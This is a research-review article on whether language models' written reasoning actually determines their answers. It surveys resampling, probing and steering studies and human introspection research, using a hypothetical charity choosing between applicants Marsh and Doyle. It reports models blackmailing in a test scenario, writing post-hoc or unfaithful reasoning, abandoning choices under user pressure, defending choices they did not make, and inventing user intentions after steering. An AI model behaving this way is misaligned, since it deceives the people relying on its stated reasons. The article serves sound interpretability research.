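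Off-policy sentences had small and inconsistent effects on the final decision, while on-policy sentences, which the model generated itself, had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail. This is partly because an off-policy sentence often doesn't fit the surrounding text. In one example, a hand-written "Actually, I'm not sure about this" appeared after a sentence about Kyle's passcode, and the model went on discussing his keycard. In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored 24.5% of hand-written sentences but only 11.4% of on-policy ones.

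That can't be the whole explanation, because hand-written sentences changed the model's immediate plan almost as often as on-policy ones did (64.7% of cases compared with 67.4%). Some of those changes must have disappeared before the final decision. A tester who checks only the next few lines could therefore overestimate an edit's effect, and checking only the final answer could lead them to conclude wrongly that the model's reasoning doesn't affect its answer. The planted rationales in the earlier sycophancy experiments were also off-policy by this definition, unless the model would have written them at that point.

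### Chance in the course of the reasoning

Resampling can show that a sentence influenced the answer. It can also show how easily the model might have written a different sentence.

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024), Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues tested how changing a single token affects a model's final answer. They took a response from GPT-3.5 and, at each token, tried every alternative with a probability of at least 5%, generating 30 continuations for each. They call a token a *forking token* if replacing it greatly changes the distribution of answers. Analysing one response took about a million tokens, which is one reason later work analysed sentences instead.

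In a physics question, when the model was about to write the value of an acceleration, the next token had a 54% chance of being "9", which led to 9.8, and a 29% chance of being "8", which led to 8.9. The equation the model had just written gives 8.9, the correct answer, but the researchers had used greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, so the software chose "9". With ordinary sampling, a random draw would have decided between the two values, although the reasoning supported only 8.9. In a different question, the most likely answer depended on whether the model wrote an opening bracket or the word "by".

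As with flips from rounding error, forks can add up over a long text even if each one is unlikely.

GPT-3.5 is an old model, and the amount of forking varied widely between tasks. The researchers detected sudden changes in 63% of answers to one letter puzzle but in none of the answers to a coin-flip puzzle. However, the arithmetic applies to any model that samples its text. At any point in a run, the chance that it will end with Marsh equals the average of the chances after each possible next sentence, weighted by how likely the model is to write that sentence. So whenever a sentence raises Marsh's chances, the model could have written others that would have lowered them.

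Here is an invented example for the charity's question:

| Opening consideration | Share of runs | Runs that then name Marsh |
|---|---|---|
| Technical skill | 50% | 94% |
| Sector knowledge | 50% | 10% |
| All runs | 100% | 52% |

Changing the opening from technical skill to sector knowledge cuts Marsh's share by 84 points. So when the model starts with technical skill and names Marsh, its argument does lead to the answer. But the model was equally likely to start with either consideration, so chance determined which argument it wrote.

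The tester can also calculate how much of the variance in the final answer comes from the opening. The total variance is 0.52 × 0.48 = 0.2496. The variance between the two openings is 0.25 × 0.84² = 0.1764, or 71% of the total, and the rest comes from later draws.

#### Which standard the reasoning meets

If the model picks Marsh less often when the argument about technical skill is removed, that argument meets the contention standard. It also comes close to meeting the contrast standard, but only for comparisons between runs with different openings. This run ended with Marsh, while another that began with sector knowledge ended with Doyle. The openings explain most of that difference, but only chance explains why the openings differed. The leaning standard is a separate matter because one run's reasoning doesn't show how often the model writes each argument.

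Even after the opening, 6% of runs end with Doyle, so the contrast standard strictly needs a later point at which the outcome is practically certain. Bogdan and colleagues treat a run as settled once more than 98% of continuations give the same answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that a model often moves from temporary guesses to a stable answer in a single step, well before its reasoning ends. Later steps left the answer's probability unchanged, so a reason that first appears in them probably didn't determine the choice. But they located the point where the answer stabilized from the model's answer probabilities after each step, so they could have missed the effect of a plan that committed the model earlier.

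The sentence at the boundary may not give a reason for the choice. Suppose the model writes an even-handed comparison and then "On balance, I'd choose Marsh." That sentence could raise Marsh's chances from 52% to 99% without giving any reason to prefer Marsh. If the earlier text had already made Marsh nearly certain, it would have almost no effect. Macar and colleagues found this in a hiring experiment, where "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a "no" 99% of the time but had almost no effect of its own.

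These cases are hard to tell apart by reading. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) describes two sentences from one solution to a geometry problem, steps 220 and 305, in which the model checks its own work. They look equally important, but only step 305 had a large effect, raising the chance of the final answer by 42 percentage points. Resampling may likewise show that the turning point in the charity's paragraph was somewhere other than the sentence about costly errors, where a reader might place it.

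#### Nearly tied job applications

The hiring experiment by Macar and colleagues is the closest to the charity's situation. Qwen3-8B read a CV for a mid-level IT job and decided whether to offer an interview. The researchers selected eight prompts on which its answers varied, and on average it answered "yes" 46.3% of the time. For each CV and each version of the applicant's name, they generated 500 complete runs and resampled once from every sentence.

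A single continuation says very little about one sentence, so the researchers grouped sentences with similar meanings and averaged their effects:

Effect = average of (share of "yes" after the sentence − share of "yes" before it)

Sentences that described an earlier job as more senior made "no" much more likely. Mentioning strengths unrelated to the job, such as being bilingual, often hurt the applicant too, though an ordinary reader would probably count bilingualism in the applicant's favour.

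The applicant's name also affected the decisions, although the reasoning almost never mentioned ethnicity or gender. The researchers compared names typical of Black women with names typical of white men. On average, differences in the kinds of sentence the model wrote accounted for 77.5% of the name's effect, although the result was statistically significant for only five of the eight CVs. The name seems to have affected the decisions largely by changing which arguments the model wrote. A statement such as "this applicant is overqualified" could therefore have led to a rejection even though the name made the model more likely to write it.

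Averaging over runs comes much closer to explaining the model's leaning than studying one run does. It shows which considerations the model tends to raise and which way each one shifts its choice. It still can't explain why seniority came up in one run but not in another with the same name.

#### Tracing a hint through the text

Resampling can also show whether an irrelevant factor affects the answer through the reasoning. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a professor's opinion. They chose 40 questions where the hint made the model pick that answer more often, by at least 10 percentage points, and for each found a piece of reasoning that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then removed the hint from the prompt, kept the first few sentences of the reasoning, and had the model continue from there 100 times.

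The model gave the hinted answer more often as the researchers kept more of this reasoning, and the share usually rose gradually. Across the collection, the word "Wait", which often introduces second thoughts, appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint. The researchers call this "nudged reasoning", in which the hint slightly biases many steps, rather than a false justification for an answer the model has already chosen.

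Some rise was inevitable, because the researchers selected only texts that ended with the hinted answer. It would be useful to compare these texts with reasoning that reached the same wrong answer without a hint. If that answer's share rose in the same way there, we could learn little from the gradual slope about how the hint worked.

The charity's tester could do the same with the order of the applications. They would take the opening sentences of reasoning written when Marsh was listed first, put them after a prompt that lists Doyle first, and let the model continue. If the model still picks Marsh at a high rate, the order mainly affected the answer through those sentences. If the rate drops back to what is usual for the Doyle-first prompt, the order also affects the answer in some other way.

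### When the test changes the mechanism

All of these tests assume that a model treats altered reasoning the way it treats its own. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) found in *Schrödinger's CoT* that this assumption can be false. They had the open model gpt-oss-20b add pairs of three-digit numbers one digit at a time, then changed one of the numbers in its reasoning.

On average, the next step followed the changed number in only 39.3% of cases. Even when the model only had to copy the sum into its final answer, it copied the changed sum about half the time and otherwise gave the original one. This looks like evidence that the model didn't rely on much of its written working.

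But the model might have relied on its working until the researchers introduced an error. Kang and colleagues tested this through *attention*, the part of the model that controls how much it draws on each earlier token. They recorded the attention patterns from problems with no errors and forced the model to use those patterns on a problem with an altered number:

| Attention pattern in one step of the addition | Answers that followed the altered number |
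|---|---|
| Free to adjust | 21.1% |
| Fixed to patterns from altered problems | 14.7% |
| Fixed to patterns from unaltered problems | 73.3% |

With its usual attention pattern, the model followed the altered number about three and a half times as often. An ordinary mistake test would therefore have greatly underestimated how much this step normally depended on the written working. The control, which used patterns from altered problems, shows that fixing the attention pattern doesn't by itself make the model follow the change.

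When the model could continue freely after an error, it usually acknowledged and corrected the error, doing so in 73.3% of a hand-checked sample of 60 continuations. In another 13.3%, it reasoned with the wrong number and then gave the right answer without explaining the difference. A correction may be real reasoning, but the model could also be returning to an answer it already had.

Addition makes errors unusually easy to detect. If a tester changes "twelve years of accounting" to "two years" in the model's reasoning, the model can check the figure against the prompt and may then rely less on what it has written. It can't check "technical skill matters most" in the same way, so altering a judgment may disrupt it less. On-policy resampling should also help, because the model could have written the replacement sentence itself, but it may still not continue exactly as it would have in an undisturbed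 run.

### Weak beliefs before the reasoning

How much the reasoning affects the answer may also depend on how close the choice is before the model starts writing. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* tested this with three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. It measured each model's initial belief by the probabilities the model gave the options when it answered without reasoning. It treated the belief as weaker when those probabilities were more even.

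When the initial belief was strong, the reasoning tended to support it, a pattern psychologists call *confirmation bias* in people. The reasoning was also shorter and included less about why the other options were wrong. When the belief was weak, the final answer was more likely to change after reasoning.

The models also depended more on reasoning when their beliefs were weak. In one experiment, a model received another model's reasoning for an answer it would not have chosen. It followed that reasoning in 38% to 51% of cases when its belief was strong and 57% to 83% when its belief was weak.

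Yet unfaithful answers were also more common when beliefs were weak. The study counts an answer as faithful if it matches the option that the reasoning supports, which four other models judge by majority vote. An answer of "Doyle" after an argument for Marsh, for example, would be unfaithful. The two findings are compatible because a model with no firm belief is easier to sway with an argument, but also has less to keep it from choosing a different option at the end.

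When the model's beliefs are strong, high agreement between its reasoning and its answer is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning influenced the answer, since post-hoc reasoning would agree too. The detailed results are correlations, mainly from one small model answering common-sense questions. They still suggest another use for the reader described earlier, who guesses each verdict from the text with the verdict removed. If the reader guesses wrong, the model's answer may not have followed its own argument.

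## Checking whether the choice came before the reasoning

Resampling shows how a run's text affects its answer, but the model may have favoured Marsh before it wrote anything. To check, a tester can try to predict the answer from the model's internal state, interrupt the model and make it answer, or alter that state and see whether the answer changes. All the evidence comes from open models.

### How to read a coming answer

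As a language model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers for each token at each layer. These numbers are its *activations*, and a *probe* is a simple classifier that predicts something from them, such as the coming answer. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, built probes for yes-or-no questions by comparing averages:

1. Give the model 500 questions. For each one, record the activations at the last token before the reasoning starts, and the answer the model eventually gives.
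2. At one layer, average the activations for the questions that ended in "yes", and do the same for "no".
3. Subtract the "no" average from the "yes" average. The result, w, is the direction in which the two groups differ.
4. For 500 new questions, use cosine similarity to measure how closely the activations point in the direction of w.

Real layers have thousands of activations, but suppose a layer had only two, which averaged (3, 1) before "yes" and (1, 2) before "no". Then w = (2, −1). A new question with activations (2, 1) has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with w, and one with activations (1, 3) has −0.14, so the first is more likely to end in "yes".

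Researchers usually measure a probe's success by its *AUC*, the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen question the model answered "yes" than to a randomly chosen one the model answered "no". Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

*Forced answering* is the truncation test described earlier, repeated at several points in the reasoning to track the answer. Each test shows what the model would answer if it had to stop at that point. The model may not have settled on that answer, because it has to name somebody even if it has no preference.

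*Steering* tests whether the direction that the probe found affects the answer. The tester adds a multiple of w to the activations while the model writes:

new activations = old activations + α × w

A positive α pushes towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". Any large disturbance can change an answer, so the tester also needs a control that applies a push of the same size in a random direction.

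### Evidence that models decide early

Cox and colleagues tested five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, none of them a reasoning model. On most tasks, the probe predicted the answer very well before the reasoning began:

| Task | AUC across the five models |
|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 |
| Judging whether behaviour is acceptable | 0.993–0.998 |
| Judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible | 0.808–0.961 |
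| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 |

Logical deduction was also the task on which reasoning improved accuracy most. The answer was probably harder to predict there because the models often needed the reasoning to work it out.

Steering along w changed more answers than the random control did, especially in the two largest models. The reasoning often changed to match the new answer. When asked whether a sentence about Lionel Messi was plausible, steering led the model to write that Messi is a basketball player. But in another case, the model correctly wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit, then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest.

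Many of the changed answers came with flawed reasoning. Cox and colleagues had another model classify the reasoning behind a sample of 200 wrong answers that steering had produced. It classified 108 as containing false statements and drawing a conclusion that didn't follow from them, 47 as reasoning consistently from false statements, and 40 as drawing the wrong conclusion from true statements.

A bigger problem is that the researchers applied the push at every token after the prompt, including those of the final answer. They acknowledge that it could therefore have changed the answer directly. The experiment shows that the direction affects the answer, but not that the model decided before reasoning.

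The result may not carry over to reasoning models either. In gpt-oss-20b, the probe was much less accurate on every task except anachronisms, and steering changed only slightly more answers than the random control did.

#### Decisions to use a tool

*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) found stronger signs of early decisions in two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. The models had to decide whether to call a tool, such as a weather service, or reply without one. A probe predicted this decision before the models began reasoning, with an AUC above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks and above 0.95 in three of the four cases.

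The probe became less accurate about 5% of the way into the reasoning, then recovered to nearly perfect accuracy by the end. Its predictions before and after the reasoning agreed more than 80% of the time, so the reasoning may still have changed a substantial minority of decisions.

The paper's summary says that steering flipped between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and benchmark. These are the rates for the strongest push with reasoning on, from 100 examples in each direction:

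| Model and benchmark | Stopped calling a tool | Started calling a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

As a control, the researchers pushed along a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task, and no decisions changed.

In one example, a user asks Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", but the only available tool sets the volume. The model normally explains that it can't play the song. When steered towards calling a tool, it reasoned that the user might want to use the volume tool, and it set the volume to 100. Two other models classified how steering had changed the reasoning. They agreed on 58 of the cases in which Qwen3-4B started calling a tool on When2Call. In 53 of those, Qwen3-4B had invented facts, settings or user intentions to justify the call.

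A model that can justify a decision imposed from outside could presumably justify its own in the same way. But here too the push continued throughout the reasoning, so the experiment can't show when an undisturbed model decides.

Indirect evidence also suggests that close decisions were easier to flip. In all eight combinations of model, benchmark and direction, the reasoning before steering was longer on average for decisions that flipped than for those that didn't. For example, when the researchers steered Qwen3-4B away from tools on When2Call, the reasoning averaged 537 tokens for decisions that flipped and 208 for those that didn't. Longer reasoning may mean that the decision was harder for the model, but length is a poor substitute for a closeness score.

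#### Easy and hard questions

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared how early a probe and a reader of the text could identify the final answers of two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. The reader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, saw the reasoning up to a given point and named the answer the reasoning model had settled on, if any. A probe on a single token worked poorly at arbitrary points in long reasoning, so the researchers used one that combined the activations of all the tokens so far.

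On MMLU-Redux, a set of fairly easy questions that mostly test recall, the probe and forced answering were highly accurate from the start, while the reader needed much more of the text. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually.

Boppana and colleagues measured how fast the accuracy of the probe and of the reader rose over the course of the reasoning. A difference near 0 between these rates means that the text revealed the answer about as fast as the activations did. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the easy questions and 0.012 on the hard ones. For gpt-oss-120b, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so part of the gap remained even on hard questions.

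In 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 runs on the easy questions, the probe's confidence began at 90% or more and never fell below that. Those runs contained fewer than half as many expressions of second thoughts or sudden realisation per step as the others (0.020 against 0.045). These expressions therefore seem to reflect real uncertainty to some extent, although they didn't consistently appear when the probe's confidence changed.

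This study comes closer than the other early-decision studies to separating close choices from settled ones. Its probes were well calibrated, so predictions made with 90% confidence were right about 90% of the time. If that also holds at the very start of a run, 90% confidence implies a closeness score of about 0.2 or less. The clearest cases of reasoning written after a decision therefore probably involved questions that weren't close.

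#### Answers that stay the same

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, forced an answer after every sentence of the reasoning. They tested four Qwen3 models and gpt-oss-20b at two levels of reasoning effort. For Qwen3-4B, they report that the forced answer changed in only 32% of queries, and that the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. The averages conceal large differences between tasks:

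| Task | Runs in which the forced answer never changed | Brief reversals per run |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | 87–99% | 0.01–0.44 |
| Writing a search query | 54–88% | 0.07–0.40 |
| Multiple choice | 50–68% | 0.97–2.29 |
| Numerical answer | 8–31% | 3.40–5.82 |

In a brief reversal, the forced answer changes for up to three sentences and then changes back. The researchers treat these reversals as noise and smooth them out by ignoring a new answer until it has lasted for several sentences. On multiple-choice questions, this reduced Qwen3-4B's average number of answer changes per run from 3.59 to 0.61.

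Smoothing is reasonable for the paper's practical aim, deciding when to stop a model early to save computation. In a close choice, though, it removes useful evidence. If Marsh's probability goes from 51% to 49% and then to 52%, the forced answer changes twice even though the probability has barely changed. A steady 52% produces no change in the answer, but the model never strongly favors either option. A tester should record the probabilities as well as the names.

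On three harder benchmarks, between 32% and 67% of the reasoning came after the last change of answer. A process with no moment of decision can produce similar figures, so they aren't strong evidence of early decisions. Suppose a model starts with no preference between two options, each sentence shifts it slightly toward one of them at random, and it picks whichever is ahead at the end. On average, half of the sentences would come after the last change of lead. Random drift can't explain the tool choices, which almost never changed from the answer given without reasoning.

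### Evidence against a general rule

In the "scales" example, the answer emerges during the reasoning. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) describes a task where this seems to happen. Qwen3.5-4B correctly solved 98.7% of logic puzzles with several candidate answers, but a probe at the end of the prompt identified the answer the model would give only 17.8% of the time, no better than chance (18.0%).

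They also found that a probe can appear to detect a decision when it has only detected the next word. If the model is about to write "Doyle knows the charity sector", its activations must contain information about the name "Doyle", even if it will eventually recommend Marsh. To separate the two, the researchers trained one probe to predict the next candidate that the model would mention and another to predict its final answer. They tested both just before the model first mentioned a wrong candidate, at a point where it hadn't yet mentioned the right one:

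| Model | Next candidate (chance) | Final answer (chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.6% (23.4%) | 22.1% (18.6%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.7% (24.4%) | 24.0% (19.2%) |

The probe could identify the final answer with high accuracy only just before the model wrote it. In Qwen3.5-4B, its accuracy was 18.2% sixteen tokens before the answer appeared in the conclusion and 85.7% one token before.

A weak probe could also have produced these low figures. Han and colleagues checked this by adding information about the final answer to the activations. At a tenth of the full strength, the probe's accuracy on Qwen3.5-4B rose to 31.7%. The probe could therefore detect a fairly weak signal of that kind, but the model might store its answer in a different form, which the probe could miss.

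The same paper reports a counterexample to its main result. When Qwen3-8B answered MMLU questions with reasoning on, the probe predicted the model's final answer much more accurately than the next option it would mention. Even before the model mentioned any option by letter, the probe's accuracy for the final answer was 40 percentage points above the baseline. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's own answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5% of the time, so it wasn't just detecting which answer was correct. The model, task, probe and positions all differed from the puzzle experiment, so it's unclear which difference mattered.

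Their steering experiment failed a check. Steering at the final answer changed none of 400 answers, so they draw no conclusion from the experiment. In an exploratory test, they replaced the activations just before one candidate's name with those from just before another's. The model then wrote the other name in 70% of cases, but its final answer changed in only 0.5%.

#### The same model with and without reasoning

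The probe results from Mendi and Bent suggest that the timing depends on how developers train and use a model. Their version of Qwen3-8B that reasons before deciding whether to speak or stay silent showed little sign of an early decision. After they trained the same model to decide directly, its decision was almost perfectly readable at the end of the prompt:

| Version and position | AUC of the probe | AUC from the prompt's text alone |
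|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, before the first word | 0.664 | 0.631 |
| Reasoning, after the last word | 0.976 | – |
| Direct decision, end of the prompt | 0.997 | 0.621 |

The last column shows the results of a simple classifier that used only the words of the prompt. This is a baseline for how well a probe could do just by detecting conversations that obviously call for a comment. For the reasoning version, the probe did hardly better than this baseline, and its AUC stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 through the first three-quarters of the reasoning.

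The high figure after the last word is less informative, because the model has written its argument by then and the probe may just detect the argument's content. The test was also small, with 196 examples in the analysis that tracked the decision through the reasoning. When Mendi and Bent used complete conversations instead of short extracts, they did find a modest early signal beyond what the text could explain.

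Before the reasoning, another probe correctly identified what kind of contribution the conversation needed, such as a correction or a definition, 50.6% of the time, against 20% by chance. The model therefore had information relevant to its decision before a probe could read the decision. Similarly, with the charity's question, a probe might detect that the model is attending to technical skill before it can detect a preference for Marsh.

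### A lean is not a commitment

When a choice is close, no probe can predict it reliably from the activations before the reasoning. Every run of the same prompt starts from the same activations (rounding errors aside), so the probe makes the same prediction each time. Its accuracy therefore can't exceed 1 − u/2, the same limit as for a prediction from fitted weights. If 52 of 100 runs end with Marsh, that limit is 52%.

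The activations before the first word can show that the model is more likely to choose Marsh, but whatever determined the choice in a particular run happened after the model started writing.

A contrary argument can change a model's answer even when the model leans strongly toward it. On the anachronism questions, Cox and colleagues' probes predicted the models' answers with AUCs of at least 0.988. Yet when the researchers replaced the model's reasoning with an argument for the opposite answer, 52% to 78% of answers changed, depending on the model. Replacing the reasoning with "..." changed only 2% to 14%, so the models usually didn't need their reasoning to reach their answers.

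The stated reasons may still not explain a close choice. In the earlier example of the two openings, the model named Marsh in 94% of the runs that began with technical skill. A probe could predict the answer accurately from that first sentence, and the next three paragraphs might add nothing. For a close choice, we need to know how soon after the first word the answer becomes predictable, and whether the reasons come before or after that point.

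### Why a high average can hide the close choices

A probe can have an excellent AUC overall and still be useless on near ties. Suppose a share c of the test questions are exact ties, for which the probe can only guess. Suppose also that it separates all the other questions perfectly, and that the ties get scores in the middle. The AUC compares pairs of questions, one that ended in "yes" and one that ended in "no". If ties are equally common in both groups, the probe has to guess only when both questions in a pair are ties, which happens in c² of the pairs, and it gets half of those right:

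AUC = 1 − c²/2

| Share of questions that are ties | Overall AUC | AUC on the ties |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.995 | 0.5 |
| 20% | 0.98 | 0.5 |
| 40% | 0.92 | 0.5 |

The probe could therefore have an AUC of 0.92 even if it can only guess on 40% of the questions. Its accuracy in the last row would be 80%, so the problem would be easier to see.

None of these studies groups its results by how evenly the model's choices split across repeated runs. They mostly group them by model and task, and some also by the direction of steering or the position in the reasoning. Boppana and colleagues come closest by grouping results by probe confidence, but a probe can be confident partway through a run even if the next run would end differently. Some of the tests probably contained few close choices. Cox and colleagues steered the model only on questions it had answered correctly, and Esakkiraja and colleagues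 used a benchmark in which some prompts may offer no tools.

Datta et al. and Boppana et al. could have checked this by running each question many times, though that would have taken considerable compute. Their results are good evidence that models often decide early when the answer is easy, but without this check they provide little evidence about near ties.

### Testing within bands of closeness

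For the charity's question, a tester could run the following check on an open model:

1. Write several hundred prompts about other pairs of applicants. Run each one 100 times to get its closeness score, and sort the prompts into bands from settled to close.
2. Train the probe on some pairs of applicants and test it on different ones, using fresh runs. If runs of the same prompt appear in both sets, the probe can simply recognise the prompt.
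3. Test the probe at the end of the prompt, after the first sentence, and at several later points. Force an answer at the same points and record the probability of each name.
4. At each point, compare the probe with a classifier that sees only the text so far, and with a probe for the next name the model will write.
5. Steer the model only while it processes the prompt, then let it reason undisturbed. Repeat this with no push and with an equally strong push in a random direction.
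6. Report accuracy and the effect of steering separately for each band.

Each band needs its own standard of comparison. The table gives the highest accuracy a probe could reach before the reasoning, and the effect of a push that lowers the logit of the usual answer by 1:

| Split between the two names | Closeness score | Highest possible accuracy | Share of the usual answer after the push |
|---|---|---|---|
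| 98–2 | 0.04 | 98% | 95% |
| 80–20 | 0.40 | 80% | 60% |
| 52–48 | 0.96 | 52% | 28% |

An accuracy of 52% would be poor in the first row but the best achievable in the last. As with the effect of order, the tester should compare the bands in logits, because the same push lowers the probability of the usual answer by 3 percentage points in the first row and 24 in the last. If the effect in logits is larger for close choices, the model's early lean matters more when the reasons are balanced.

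The results after the first sentence are the most useful for close choices. If the probe's accuracy jumps from 52% to nearly 100% at that point, and the text-only classifier does much worse, the model has probably chosen an answer that its text doesn't yet reveal. Reasons that first appear later are then likely to be post-hoc, which the tester can check by resampling them. If accuracy rises only as the model compares the applicants, the comparison may well have shaped the choice.

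With one run per prompt, a tester needs about 195 close prompts to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a probe accuracy of 60% from guessing. Running the same prompt again adds little when the probe makes its prediction before the reasoning starts, because the prediction is the same every time.

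## Asking the model afterwards why it chose

The easiest way to find out why a model recommended Marsh is to ask it, and it will nearly always give an answer. But that answer is weaker evidence than reasoning the model wrote before it named Marsh, because only the earlier reasoning could have influenced the choice, even though it may also be post-hoc. The model also writes the later explanation with its recommendation already in its context.

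Suppose the charity tells the model to reply with only a name. Runs that end with Marsh and runs that end with Doyle are then identical until the software draws the name. If the model, when asked why, praises technical skill after "Marsh" and sector knowledge after "Doyle", the difference must come from the name itself or from random draws during the explanation. In principle the model could report its leaning, because its later computation can use the activations that gave Marsh a 52% chance. But it has no reason to report for why this run produced one name and not the other, because the random draw decided that.

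A model that reasoned before choosing may have more information to use in explaining its choice, provided that the product still includes that reasoning in the model's input when the user asks the follow-up question.

### Four identical pairs of stockings

Psychologists found a similar problem in people. In 1977, Nisbett and Wilson described two studies in which passers-by picked the best-quality article from a row of clothes. In one, 378 people compared four different nightgowns, and in the other, 52 people compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings. In both studies, people chose the article on the far right disproportionately often. With the stockings, they chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most.

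None of the shoppers mentioned the stockings' position when the interviewers asked for their reasons, and virtually all of them denied that it mattered when the interviewers suggested it, usually with a worried glance. The shoppers insisted that they had chosen the better stockings, according to a commentary on Newell and Shanks (2014), *Unconscious influences on decision making*, but the interviewer had just asked them which pair was best.

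Another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments resembles the hint tests on language models. They had 81 students memorise pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later asked them to name things, such as a detergent. On average, the word pairs raised the share of students who gave the intended answer, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. The students explained that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. When asked directly, about a third said that the word pairs had probably affected them.

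Nisbett and Wilson estimated how many students the word pairs had really influenced by subtracting the number who gave the same answers without them. They then compared this estimate with the number of students who reported the influence. Across the eight target words, the number who reported it ranged from zero to more than twice (244%) the number influenced. As in the hint tests, about half of those who said "Tide" would have said it anyway, and for them "my mother uses Tide" may be a good explanation.

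People may explain themselves using the same general knowledge that an outsider would use. In another study, students read an extract from a novel, with or without a description of a baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the extract's emotional impact, yet 86% of the students who read it said it had increased the impact. Students who first read the extract without the description predicted much the same effect as the others reported.

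#### Objections to the stockings study

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that people in some of the studies may have been right to say that something else mattered more.

Newell and Shanks doubt that position itself was the cause. The shoppers may have worked from left to right, switching to each new pair if it was at least as good as the last. Because the stockings were identical, that rule would always lead them to choose the rightmost pair. A shopper who followed it could honestly deny that position mattered, but this doesn't explain why nobody mentioned the rule, a question raised in the commentary.

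The commentary itself objects that the study invited people to make something up. No pair was better than the others, so any reason for preferring one was bound to be wrong. People may still report their reasons well when they have some. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reply to the stockings study, argues that sceptics have confused the process of deciding with its psychological causes. On that view, a shopper might know how she compared the stockings without knowing what made the comparison favour one pair.

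These objections are a better defense of introspection in ordinary decisions than in near ties. The commentary itself lists "hard cases", where the available reasons don't readily settle the matter, among the poor conditions for introspection. The stockings had no relevant differences, so choosing between them was a case of picking. Marsh and Doyle do differ, so the model can give true reasons for choosing either, which makes it harder to notice when those reasons don't explain the choice.

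### Defending a choice one did not make

The stockings study shows that the group's explanations were wrong on the whole, but not which shoppers would have chosen the same pair in another position. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues tested individual explanations. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked the person to explain the choice.

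People noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% when every later sign of detection was counted. Raters who didn't know which photographs had been swapped found the explanations for swapped and unswapped photographs equally emotional, detailed and certain. Some explanations must have been invented, as when somebody who had picked a blonde woman claimed to have liked her dark hair. Others clearly described the original choice, as when somebody holding a picture of a solemn woman said that she had smiled. Johansson and colleagues called the failure to notice *choice blindness*. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presented it as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work.

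Similar faces didn't make the swaps harder to spot, so people weren't simply mixing up two lookalikes. But a person can clearly prefer one of two similar faces, and the experiment didn't measure how nearly tied each person found them.

Johansson told a British Psychological Society digest that interviews after the experiment had ruled out the possibility that people noticed the swap but were too polite to say so. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* also reports that the effect persists when researchers allow for attention, engagement and social effects. But Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, cites a 2025 study of pupil size which suggests that some people detect a swap without reporting it.

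Wu's own experiment also found that people's later explanations can retain traces of their original choice even when they don't object to a swap. Fifty people compared pairs of chatbot replies, and on four of each person's 20 trials, the next page presented the rejected reply as the one they had selected. They failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps. Yet only 21% of the explanations drew on the rejected reply, while 34.5% still described the chosen one and 35.5% were too vague to match to either. Language models did most of this sorting, with manual checks.

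### Telling a model that it chose the other option

Wu then ran a version of the test on fifteen language models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Each model compared 200 pairs of chatbot replies, chose the better one and gave its reasons, which stayed in the conversation. The next message took one of three forms:

- *False attribution*: the user calmly says that the model preferred the reply it had rejected, and asks what makes that reply stronger.
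- *Open pressure*: the user describes the model's choice correctly but says that the other reply is much better and that the model should reconsider.
- *Control*: the user repeats the wording of the false attribution, but with the correct choice.

The control separates the effect of the false claim from the effect of asking again. Nine models accepted the false claim in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0%. Under open pressure, thirteen models switched to the other reply at a median rate of 91.4%. The other two are excluded from that figure because a coding error had combined pressure with false attribution.

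Combining the conditions would make models appear to forget their choices. Most models correct a user who misreports their choice but abandon that choice when the user objects to it, much as they did in the earlier tests with opposing opinions.

Some models defend a choice they did not make. In a pilot test, DeepSeek-V3 chose Response B, saying that it offered practical steps and that Response A was unhelpful and repetitive. When the user thanked it for choosing A, it praised A as focused and clear and called B a confusing tangent. But it accepted only this one of the 100 false claims in the pilot.

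Wu also tested first answers that gave a choice without reasons. Acceptance of the false claim then rose by a statistically significant amount in only four of the fifteen models, although Wu writes in the paper's summary that it surged from near zero to over 50%. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate did rise by that much, from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models continued to detect nearly every false claim, and one accepted fewer than before.

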